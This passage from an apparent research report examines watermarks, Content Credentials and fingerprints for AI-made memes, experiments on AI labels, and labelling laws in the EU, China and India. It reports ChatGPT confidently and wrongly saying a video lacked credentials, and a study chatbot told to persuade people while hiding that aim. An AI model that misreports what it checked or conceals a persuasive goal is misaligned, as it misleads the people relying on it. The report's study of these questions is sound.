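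A longer mark is a better solution. Suppose a mark has 136 bits and the detector requires 95 matches. If each bit of the mark is read correctly with probability 0.80, the detector would find the mark 99.8% of the time, and it would mistake only about one unmarked picture in 480,000 for a marked one. But it is hard to fit so many bits into a picture without making each one more fragile.

All these figures assume that damage to one bit is independent of damage to the others. Real damage may instead be concentrated in some copies. Suppose that 60% of copies keep every bit, while the other 40% are so badly damaged that each bit is correct only half the time. The average bit is still correct with probability 0.80, but the 20-bit detector would find the mark in 60% of copies instead of 21%. The average error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how often a mark will survive.

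Bits read from unmarked pictures are not quite like fair coin flips either, so the real rate of chance matches could differ from one in 5,000. Gowal and colleagues instead set SynthID's threshold by running the detector on a large collection of pictures. SynthID also scores whether a mark is present, so it can detect one without reading the whole message correctly.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short description of a picture, stored in a company's database, so it can help identify a copy even if no mark of origin survives in the file. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid, then records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if nearly all 64 digits agree. Companies already use more advanced versions to find copyrighted videos and known images of child abuse.

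A match can survive compression or a change of file format, because these barely affect the brightness of large areas. A white caption box over the top quarter of the picture could change 16 of the fingerprint's 64 digits. Adding the box above the picture would also change the image's shape, so most squares would no longer line up. Young and colleagues note that fingerprint matching can miss an element that two files share unless the files are very similar overall.

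Different memes can also have nearly identical fingerprints, because thousands of people put their own captions on the same template. A match could lead an investigator from a piece of propaganda to a harmless joke that uses the same photograph. Young and colleagues warn that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, and they recommend that a person check possible matches.

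As the database grows, mistaken matches become more common and storage costs rise. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company might have to delete fingerprints after a certain time. That would be a particular problem for memes, because people often revive old ones.

### From screenshot to repost

Suppose a new meme starts with Content Credentials, a hidden watermark and a visible mark in the corner, and the company has stored the meme's fingerprint. The table shows what would probably happen at each step as the meme spreads.

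| Step | Content Credentials | Hidden watermark (SynthID) | Visible corner mark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives | Usually matches |
| Crop | Lost, unless the editing program supports them | Usually survives | Often lost | May not match |
| New caption | Lost, unless the editing program supports them | Usually survives | Survives unless the caption covers it | May not match |
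| Recompression | Lost or no longer valid | Usually survives | Survives | Usually matches |
| Reposting | Often lost | Usually survives | Survives | Usually matches |

Content Credentials are the most informative of these marks and the easiest to lose. A screenshot loses them because it is a new file that contains only what was on the screen. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that all eight large platforms tested removed the credentials from a Sora video.

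SynthID did much better in tests by Gowal and colleagues. They set the detector to wrongly identify about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures as marked. It found the mark in every picture with added text or a logo, and in more than 99.9% of pictures after crops, rotations or compression. The hardest test combined several edits at their strongest settings. SynthID-O still detected 98% of its marks, compared with between about 4% and 56% for the seven other watermarks tested.

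SynthID's own developers ran these tests, using photographs. They acknowledge that logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and pictures with large areas of one colour are harder to mark, and that a system can leave a nearly uniform picture unmarked. Many memes are flat cartoons, so the published rates may be too optimistic for them.

In the summer of 2026, a picture circulated that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in great distress in a hospital bed. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture, even though someone had taken a screenshot of it. The case shows that a mark can survive ordinary copying outside the laboratory, but fakes whose marks did not survive would be much less likely to make the news.

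People can often remove marks of origin, and Young and colleagues expect skilled state operators to be able to defeat all the methods described here.

### A redrawn meme starts again

A mark can link copies of the same picture, but it usually cannot link versions that different generators drew for different cultures. Zhao and colleagues' pipeline draws each new picture from a written description, so none of the original pixels remain. Any hidden watermark in them is lost, and a fingerprint of the original is unlikely to match. The new picture has only the marks, if any, that the second generator adds.

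A campaign that adapted one message for ten cultures could therefore produce ten pictures with no shared mark. If they all came from one company's generator, the company might be able to connect them through its records of who requested them, but an outside investigator would not have those records.

### When a mark gives the wrong impression

A hidden watermark can contain a reference number that leads to a signed manifest in a company's database, which partly solves the problem of lost credentials. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from checking a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, and only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the attached manifest was valid and its hash matched the picture, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

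A new caption changes the hash, so an edited meme would fail both tests unless the editing program had signed the new version. Its watermark might show that part of the picture came from a certain generator, but not what someone had changed since. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to specialists. Under that rule, most viewers would learn nothing about a recaptioned meme, even if its watermark were readable.

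The recommendation is sensible because an accurate AI label can be used to discredit a genuine photograph. For example, someone could use an AI editor to change an unimportant background detail in a real picture of a politician taking a bribe, and the editor would correctly mark the result as AI-edited. A tool that reported only "made or edited with AI" would then encourage people to dismiss the bribe as a fake. Full Content Credentials could prevent this by showing the original picture and the area that changed, but these details are usually the first to be lost.

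### Which generators add marks?

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), images from ChatGPT and its other main tools have also had SynthID watermarks since May 2026. OpenAI adopted SynthID, which is Google's system, because screenshots, resizing and uploads can destroy credentials. Google also uses both methods, and says it has put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026).

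Despite these figures, a picture from a large company may have no mark. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* warns that coverage can vary with the product, model, file type and export method. When The Washington Post tested Sora in October 2025, the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark.

In March 2026, pictures from Meta AI did not seem to have Content Credentials, although Meta is on the coalition's steering committee. Meta instead used an older kind of label from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some of these labels, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

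Open-weight models are a larger gap. A developer can supply a watermarking program with such a model, but people who run the model on their own computers decide whether to use the program. Those with most reason to hide a picture's origin can therefore choose tools that don't add a mark. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has used an openly available watermark, but Gowal and colleagues say it is difficult to track how much people use it. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open models to have no marks.

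### Who can read the marks?

A hidden watermark is useful only to someone with the right detector. Google lets people upload a picture to its Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made it. OpenAI has a public tool for checking its own images and audio, but the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, noted in 2026 that it could not yet check videos. Someone with a meme of unknown origin may have to try several companies' tools.

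Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and TikTok, that the publication and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at in August 2026. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator.

Asking a chatbot can be worse than having no detector, because it may answer confidently without checking properly. In January 2026, The Decoder gave ChatGPT a Sora video that had Content Credentials, and ChatGPT said it could find none. OpenAI has since released a separate checking tool, which is a better choice for its images than asking ChatGPT.

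### What do platforms show?

Most people will never upload a meme to a detector, so they will learn its origin only if the platform reads the mark and displays it. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that platforms often did not.

In The Washington Post's test, only YouTube labelled the Sora video. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which viewers had to click to see. The Post tested only one video, with the default settings, but Indicator, which reports on digital deception, found the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools.

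AI labeling had improved somewhat by March 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit that used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | AI posts that the platform labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

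Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The two audits used different material, so changes in the generators may explain part of the improvement. Google, for instance, had begun adding Content Credentials more consistently. The result also depended on which device Indicator used to upload a file, which a viewer could not know.

Young and colleagues posted one picture from Microsoft Designer, with its Content Credentials, on five platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed its origin automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the examples they show have a label only because the person posting the picture chose to add one. A propagandist who wants to hide the use of AI will not add that label.

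Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. A platform could, for example, use them to investigate a network of accounts. This may be useful, but it does not inform the people who see the meme.

The auditors also gave the platforms a fairly easy task, because they had made the files themselves and knew which tools they had used. A meme often reaches a platform as a screenshot of a copy, with its credentials already gone. Platforms could still label it if they searched for hidden watermarks, but they probably label a larger share of new files than of memes that have been circulating for a week.

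### Visible marks by default

Daepp and colleagues recommend that generators add by default a visible or audible mark that users can remove. They accept that removal is easy but argue that many creators would leave the mark in place, since some in India already add one by choice. They also argue that seeing the marks often would teach people how widely others use AI, and that removing one could be evidence in court of an intent to deceive.

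The claim that many people would keep the marks is plausible, because people often leave default settings alone. But it comes from interviews rather than a test, and a professional who fears a defamation case has more reason to keep a mark than someone posting anonymously. Not all companies are moving in this direction. Gemini, for example, has dropped its visible mark.

A missing mark on a meme suggests an intention to deceive only if there is evidence of who removed it and why. Someone may crop a picture to fit a phone screen and cut off the mark without noticing it, and ten people may then share the cropped version. A missing mark is also no evidence of intent if the picture came from a model that never added one.

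Visible marks can also mislead, since anyone can paste an AI logo onto a genuine photograph to make people doubt it. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms compare a visible mark with the signed data in the file, which would help when those data are still there.

### Could a mark expose an anonymous satirist?

The privacy risk depends on what the mark contains. A visible logo usually identifies a program that thousands of other people also use. Content Credentials on an AI picture normally list the AI company as the signer. The credentials on The Washington Post's test video, for example, named Sora and listed OpenAI as the issuer. So a satirist who posts such a picture anonymously does not necessarily reveal their name to viewers.

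The company may still be able to find out who made the picture by matching a reference number in the watermark to an account. A government could then demand the account holder's details. The mark could even identify the person directly, since giving everyone on Earth a different number takes only 33 bits and SynthID-O has room for 136. Gowal and colleagues describe using these bits to distinguish models and business customers, but note that other researchers have proposed watermarks with a number for each user. Because the mark is hidden, a satirist could not tell by looking at the picture whether it contained such a number.

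The current C2PA system relies on certificates that identify the signer, which can be a problem for artists who sign their own work. A cartoonist who mocks a government, for example, might want to prove that a series of drawings came from the same person without revealing who that person is. Microsoft has explored signatures that use a pseudonym or hide the signer's identity more completely, and has released an experimental program for the most protective kind.

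Content Credentials could expose satirists, though there seems to be no documented case of this so far. The risk is serious because a repressive government could identify a critic from the same record that would help a court identify a foreign propagandist. A mark that shows only that a picture was made with AI carries much less of this risk than one that can be traced to a person, but it is also less useful to an investigator.

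### What does a missing mark mean?

A missing mark does not show that a picture is genuine. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the company's checking tool might find nothing in an AI picture if someone has removed the credentials, copying has damaged the watermark, or the picture came from an older model or another company. The tool therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

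The audits allow a rough estimate of how much a missing label should change a viewer's belief about whether a picture is AI-made. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform never labels a genuine picture by mistake. Before looking for a label, a viewer should assume any one picture has a 20% chance of being AI-made.

| Share of AI pictures that get a label | AI pictures without a label | Genuine pictures | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made |
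|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, as on LinkedIn | 66 | 800 | 7.6% |
| 14%, as on Instagram | 171 | 800 | 17.6% |

A missing label is almost no reassurance at Instagram's rate. It is more informative about an average picture at LinkedIn's rate, but propaganda is different because operators who use an open-weight model or post screenshots will produce far more than their share of the unlabelled pictures. Better labelling of ordinary AI pictures could make these operators' pictures seem more trustworthy without making them easier to detect.

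Marking genuine photographs is in some ways easier, because the person who posts one often wants the mark to survive. Several recent cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone can attach Content Credentials when they take a picture. Some of the journalists Daepp and colleagues interviewed wanted a quick way to check such records during fast-moving events. A newspaper could publish a signed original, and readers could compare it with the altered version in a meme.

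Young and colleagues expect that as signed pictures become more common, viewers may grow suspicious of unsigned ones. Someone who films police violence on an old phone that can't sign its videos, or who removes identifying data for their own safety, could then struggle to convince people that a genuine video is real.

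## Does telling people that AI made a meme weaken its effect?

A platform's label could change whether viewers believe that AI made a meme, whether they believe what the meme claims, and whether it shifts their attitude towards its target. One can change without the others. A viewer of the cartoon of the sleeping minister might accept that AI drew it, still believe the unemployment figure in the caption, and still think less of the minister. A propagandist cares most about the viewer's attitude, but many experiments on AI labels measure only how credible the content seems.

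### Labels on written messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports one of the most direct tests of attitudes, which used text rather than memes. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages supporting four policies, such as allowing American colleges to pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors by hand. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

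The messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Only 31% of those without a label guessed that AI had written the message, so the AI label gave most readers new information. But it did not significantly change their support for the policy, how accurate they thought the message was or their willingness to share it. Support differed by 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's effect.

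Older people were a partial exception, responding about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, because they could test whether a label reduces persuasion only if the messages persuaded people. They also described the AI as an expert, which a platform's label would not do. They suggest that labels may have unusually little effect on messages based on facts and evidence, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Memes rarely contain much argument, so the result may not apply to them.

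### Labels on misleading pictures

A realistic picture can seem to prove that something happened, so learning that AI made it should matter more than learning that AI wrote an argument. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested this in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), using two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One of the false claims was that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

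In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) compared AI labels with fact-checks and community notes. They used X's image generator, Grok, to make ten pictures for false posts about climate change and immigration, including one of the Frisian Islands under water. In a representative sample of 1,018 Dutch adults, each person saw one post with an AI label, a fact-check, a community note or none of these. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how credible the picture was and how much they agreed with the claim.

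| What people saw | Credibility of the picture | Agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| "Made with AI" | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| "Flagged by independent fact-checkers" | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| "Readers added context" | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the type of label explained less than 1% of the variation in either rating. Weikmann and colleagues' conclusion that labels were ineffective overall is too strong. Agreement with the claim was 0.23 points (about 0.12 standard deviations) lower with the AI label than without one, which is close to the effect in the larger American study. With only about 250 people in each group, the Dutch experiment would miss an effect of that size more often than not. Both studies are consistent with a small effect on belief.

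The Dutch comparison also provides little evidence about how real AI labels, fact-checks and community notes differ. The researchers put the same short message under every heading, saying that the picture was made with AI and that the claim was misleading, and changed only the source. Real community notes usually explain what is wrong with a post, while real AI labels usually don't indicate whether the claim is true.

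For the immigration posts alone, the community note did reduce agreement with the false claims, from 3.31 to 2.56. It also lowered the picture's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who had found the pictures more credible to begin with and so had more belief to correct. No label had a clear effect on responses to the climate posts. This difference could be due to the topics, the particular pictures or chance, since the comparison splits an already modest sample in two.

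### "Made with AI" or "misleading"?

A label can describe the process that produced a picture or warn of the harm it might do. Wittenberg and colleagues compared both kinds in their first experiment:

| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Stated willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | No significant change |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | Fell |
| "False" | −0.23 | Fell |

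In the second experiment, labeling the picture as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. If anything, this was slightly less than the sum of the two statements' separate effects.

Stronger labels such as "False" or "Manipulated" seem preferable for stopping a false meme, but a platform can't apply them just because the file contains a mark from an AI generator. Someone first has to verify the content and decide that it misleads people, which is slow. These labels would also be unfair for most AI-made memes, because earlier research has found that people take words such as "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that someone intended to deceive them.

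Even a label that only describes how an image was made can feel like an accusation. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta hurriedly changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The newer wording is less likely to offend a photographer who made a small edit, but it gives viewers less information.

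### People can know that a video is fake and still use it

People can believe that AI made something and still believe its content, even when the content is a plain factual claim. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which an invented local official admits to taking a bribe. In one experiment, some people saw it without a warning, some after a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some after a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which background noise hid the confession.

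| Condition | Judged the official guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% |
| Confession hidden by noise | 10.4% |

The specific warning helped a great deal, but nearly half the people who received it still treated the fake as evidence of guilt. Some may not have believed the warning, but that doesn't fully explain the result. In an earlier experiment with the same video, 28 of the 52 people who received the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

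Another possible explanation is that some participants answered according to what happened in the story. The official was a fictional character, and knowing that a film is fiction doesn't normally make viewers think its murderer is innocent. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility. Their groups were also small, and only 34 people saw the deepfake after a specific warning.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found a similar gap between knowing that a video is fake and discounting what it says. In its second experiment, with nearly 1,000 people, a warning accounted for about 18% of the variation in how fake a video seemed, but only about 6% of the variation in how reliable people thought its information was.

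These findings support the idea that a propaganda meme can work by association. If a fake can make someone look guilty of taking a bribe even to people who know it is fake, a label is unlikely to undo the effect of a joke that makes a politician look ridiculous, since the joke doesn't depend on anyone believing the scene is real.

### What labels do to everything else

If viewers know that a platform labels AI pictures, they may assume that an unlabelled picture is authentic, or even that its caption is true. Researchers call this the implied-authenticity effect.

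Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on AI-made pictures in April 2025 with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone judged the claims in the same 24 news-like posts, half of which had AI-made pictures. Some claims were true and others false, so the researchers could see whether labels made people think harder or just gave them a shortcut. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw labels on the AI pictures, but for one of these groups the researchers deliberately mislabelled some pictures.

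| | The claim was false | The claim was true |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-made picture** | People believed it less | People believed it less |
| **Human-made picture** | People believed it more | No significant change |

Labeling AI pictures made people slightly better at rejecting the false claims that came with them. They correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But they also became more likely to doubt true claims with AI pictures and to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They apparently took the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it only described the picture.

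To measure the overall result, the researchers calculated each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of true claims that the person accepted, *F* is the share of false claims they accepted, and *z* converts each share to a position on a normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was barely significant, and it depends on the mix of posts. The result for labels would be better in a feed where nearly every false claim came with a labelled AI picture.

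Real feeds are probably less favourable to labels than this experiment was. Among the misleading posts on X that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, posts with other pictures or videos outnumbered those with media that users had recognised as AI-made by roughly ten to one. Suppose that a label reduces mistaken belief in an AI fake by 2.8 percentage points, as in this experiment, and that all the posts get equal attention. If labels also raised belief in the other misleading posts by just 0.3 points, the harm would cancel the benefit. The real side effect may be smaller than that, because labels are rarer in an ordinary feed than in the experiment, where people may have noticed them more.

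The evidence for implied authenticity is also mixed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no such effect on unlabelled headlines. The effect may differ between pictures and headlines, or one of the results may be due to chance.

If the effect is real, incomplete labelling makes it worse. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues had experts examine 500 posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube about subjects such as elections and public health. The platforms had put an AI label on only 33% of the posts the experts identified as deepfakes. The rest would have wrongly reassured a viewer who trusted the labels.

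The evidence that labels reduce trust in accurate content is firmer. Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had produced them entirely. In an experiment on science posts with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct information seem less credible and false information more credible, which they call a "truth-falsity crossover effect". The increase for false information conflicts with the results for pictures, perhaps because some readers think AI is knowledgeable about science. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

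General warnings have a similar drawback. When Clark and Lewandowsky warned people that deepfakes exist and then showed them a genuine recording of the confession, people became less sure of the official's guilt, although they were no more likely to call the recording a fake. The researchers recommend avoiding such warnings.

### Do people stop noticing labels?

People may also ignore labels once they have seen enough of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that warnings lose some of their effect with repetition. Some of their own participants said they had missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post in a survey. People scrolling quickly through a feed would presumably miss more labels.

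AI labels may also come to seem routine as honest organisations use AI more. When AI pictures were unusual in news posts, a label may have suggested that something was wrong. If labels become routine, the unfair penalty on true claims would shrink, but labels would also become much less effective against false ones, since both effects seem to come from the same suspicion of AI. To test this, researchers would need to follow people for months in a feed with labels, whereas these experiments each took a single session.

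### Obvious cartoons

Unlike the pictures in these experiments, most AI memes are obviously not photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues chose only realistic AI pictures, and Weikmann and colleagues discarded those that people in a trial run too easily recognised as fake. Both choices made sense for studying deception, but they leave the effect of a label on an obvious cartoon untested.

The closest evidence comes from chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label.

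Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. But in every group, 98% or 99% already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information and little reason to respond differently.

An AI label on a Lego Trump is probably just as redundant. It could also fail even if it told people something new. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, readers believed a label that gave them new information, but it did not affect whether they found the argument persuasive. Someone who laughs at the minister asleep at a desk may likewise find the meme just as funny after learning that AI made it. Some participants in focus groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues even named humour as a use of AI that they might view favourably.

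A label might still affect whether readers believe the caption. If they assume that AI did everything, they might suspect that it also invented the unemployment figure, even if a person looked it up. That doubt would be useful if the figure were wrong, but the label would cast the same doubt on a correct one. Readers could then learn less from an accurate political cartoon and still find it just as insulting.

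Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't settle whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people often don't know who or what made a post. Their caution applies most to realistic pictures and to memes whose style gives no clue to their origin. For an obvious cartoon, the missing information is usually who paid for it.

### Warnings about persuasion

Warning people about someone's purpose has reduced persuasion more than telling them AI is involved, at least in conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what position to argue for and how to persuade people, and directed it to hide that it was trying to persuade them. This group's views changed by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger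 penalties for it. The instruction to conceal the goal may have been especially off-putting, but the experiment didn't test it separately from the rest of the disclosure.

A more general warning had a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short paragraph explaining that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

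Across both experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI, so they seem to have made people more careful in the conversation without making them more cynical about the technology. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether a warning would also weaken a chatbot that was trying to correct a false belief.

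Such warnings do not always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Orchinik and Rand mostly tested arguments against people's own views, which may be easier to resist than agreement. Many memes circulate among people who already agree with them, so the chatbot result is relevant to memes.

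None of these experiments used memes. Someone who talks with a chatbot for several minutes has time to remember the warning and think of objections, but someone may look at a meme for only two seconds. The warning would also surprise people less, because most people who see a cartoon of a sleeping minister can tell that its maker dislikes the minister.

Viewers might learn more from information about the sponsor. On a Lego video, the statement "the Iranian government commissions work from this group" could be news to an American who thought a fellow citizen had made it. It is uncertain how much this would help. The video that GB News captioned as Iranian propaganda still drew many viewers, but that doesn't show whether the caption made it less persuasive.

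A sponsor label is also much harder to apply than an AI label. A program can sometimes read the mark an AI generator leaves in a file, but finding a hidden sponsor may take months of investigation. If platforms rely on people to declare their sponsors, only honest campaigns will carry accurate labels, because covert ones will lie.

### Reasons to label AI content anyway

Labels can be worthwhile even if they don't reduce persuasion. Viewers may have a right to know how the pictures they see were made, much as shoppers may want to know where a product comes from whether or not it changes what they buy. Among participants who saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real social media platforms and 13.5% did not. Process labels also convey what they are meant to. In the study by Wittenberg and colleagues, people rated "AI-Generated" as much more helpful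 than "Misleading" for understanding how a picture was made.

Labels' weak effect on persuasion is an advantage for honest uses of AI. When an Indian candidate uses AI to dub a speech into another language, the label should tell voters that the voice is synthetic without making them reject what the candidate said. If the label sharply reduced the speech's effect, campaigns would have an incentive to hide their use of AI rather than disclose it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled content got less engagement, so some of this incentive may already exist.

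People may support labels partly because they believe others need them. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Un)desirable shield*, surveyed 2,373 Americans about warning labels on AI-made political disinformation during the 2024 presidential election. People who thought the labels influenced others were more likely to support restrictions on such content. Those who thought the labels influenced themselves were more likely to take steps such as learning about AI, but not more likely to support regulation. The survey measured beliefs about labels, which are poor evidence of whether labels work, but it suggests that labels could remain popular even if experiments keep finding small effects.

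Labels can also be useful to researchers. To measure how much political content is AI-made, they now have to rely on detectors that make many mistakes or on users who happen to notice. A reliable label would let them count posts directly and compare how far they spread. For this work, and for investigating networks of accounts, an accurate record in the platform's database matters more than a notice on the screen. The platform could keep that record for every AI picture and save the most prominent notices for realistic ones, where viewers are most likely to learn something from them.

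## What does the law require, and how does it treat satire?

The European Union, China, India and California all require at least some makers of AI tools to mark AI-generated pictures. They differ on whether platforms and the people who post the pictures also have duties, and on how they treat satire. Many American states also have laws on AI in elections, but federal judges have struck down several of them on free-speech grounds.

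### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for companies that supply AI systems and for those who use them. A supplier must mark synthetic pictures, audio, video and text so that software can detect that they are AI-made. The duty applies to harmless drawings as well as fakes, but not to tools that only help with standard editing. It also applies to open-source systems, which the Act exempts from many of its other rules.

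The user's duty is narrower. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers that the content is artificial by the time they first see it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A Lego version of Trump is not a deepfake because it would not appear authentic. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose, so many people who post memes are exempt.

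The law imposes a lighter disclosure duty on satire but doesn't fully exempt it. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", its maker must still disclose that it contains AI-made material, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in a film's credits. A deadpan fake that many viewers believe may not count as "evidently" satirical, even if its maker meant it as a joke.

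Most of these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed one of them through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the law firm Cooley says came into force on 27 July. According to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), suppliers with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That period has ended, so the duty now applies to those older systems too.

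Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Content published before the rules applied does not need a label.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on how to comply. Independent experts wrote the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A company can comply in another way, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

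Article 50 does not require platforms to label their users' posts. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms can take to reduce risks to society.

### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, impose duties on toolmakers, platforms and the people who post. An image generator must put a visible label on the picture and identify the service and the item in the file's metadata. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain that they will be responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

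Platforms have to check the metadata of uploaded files, and the label they show depends on what they find:

- If the metadata identify the content as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-made.
- If the metadata do not, but the user declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made.
- If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-made.

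Platforms can show a label without claiming to be certain that content is AI-generated, which is a sensible response to lost metadata. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label.

The measures do not exempt satire. They set no fines of their own and leave the authorities to punish violations under other laws.

### India

India's AI labelling rules took effect on 20 February 2026, as amendments to the IT rules that govern online platforms. They apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning AI-made or altered audio and pictures that show a person or event in a way people would probably find indistinguishable from reality. Ordinary good-faith editing is exempt. Satire is not exempt, but most cartoons fall outside the definition.

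A company that offers a tool for making such content must label the content prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata with an identifier. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the synthetic uploads.

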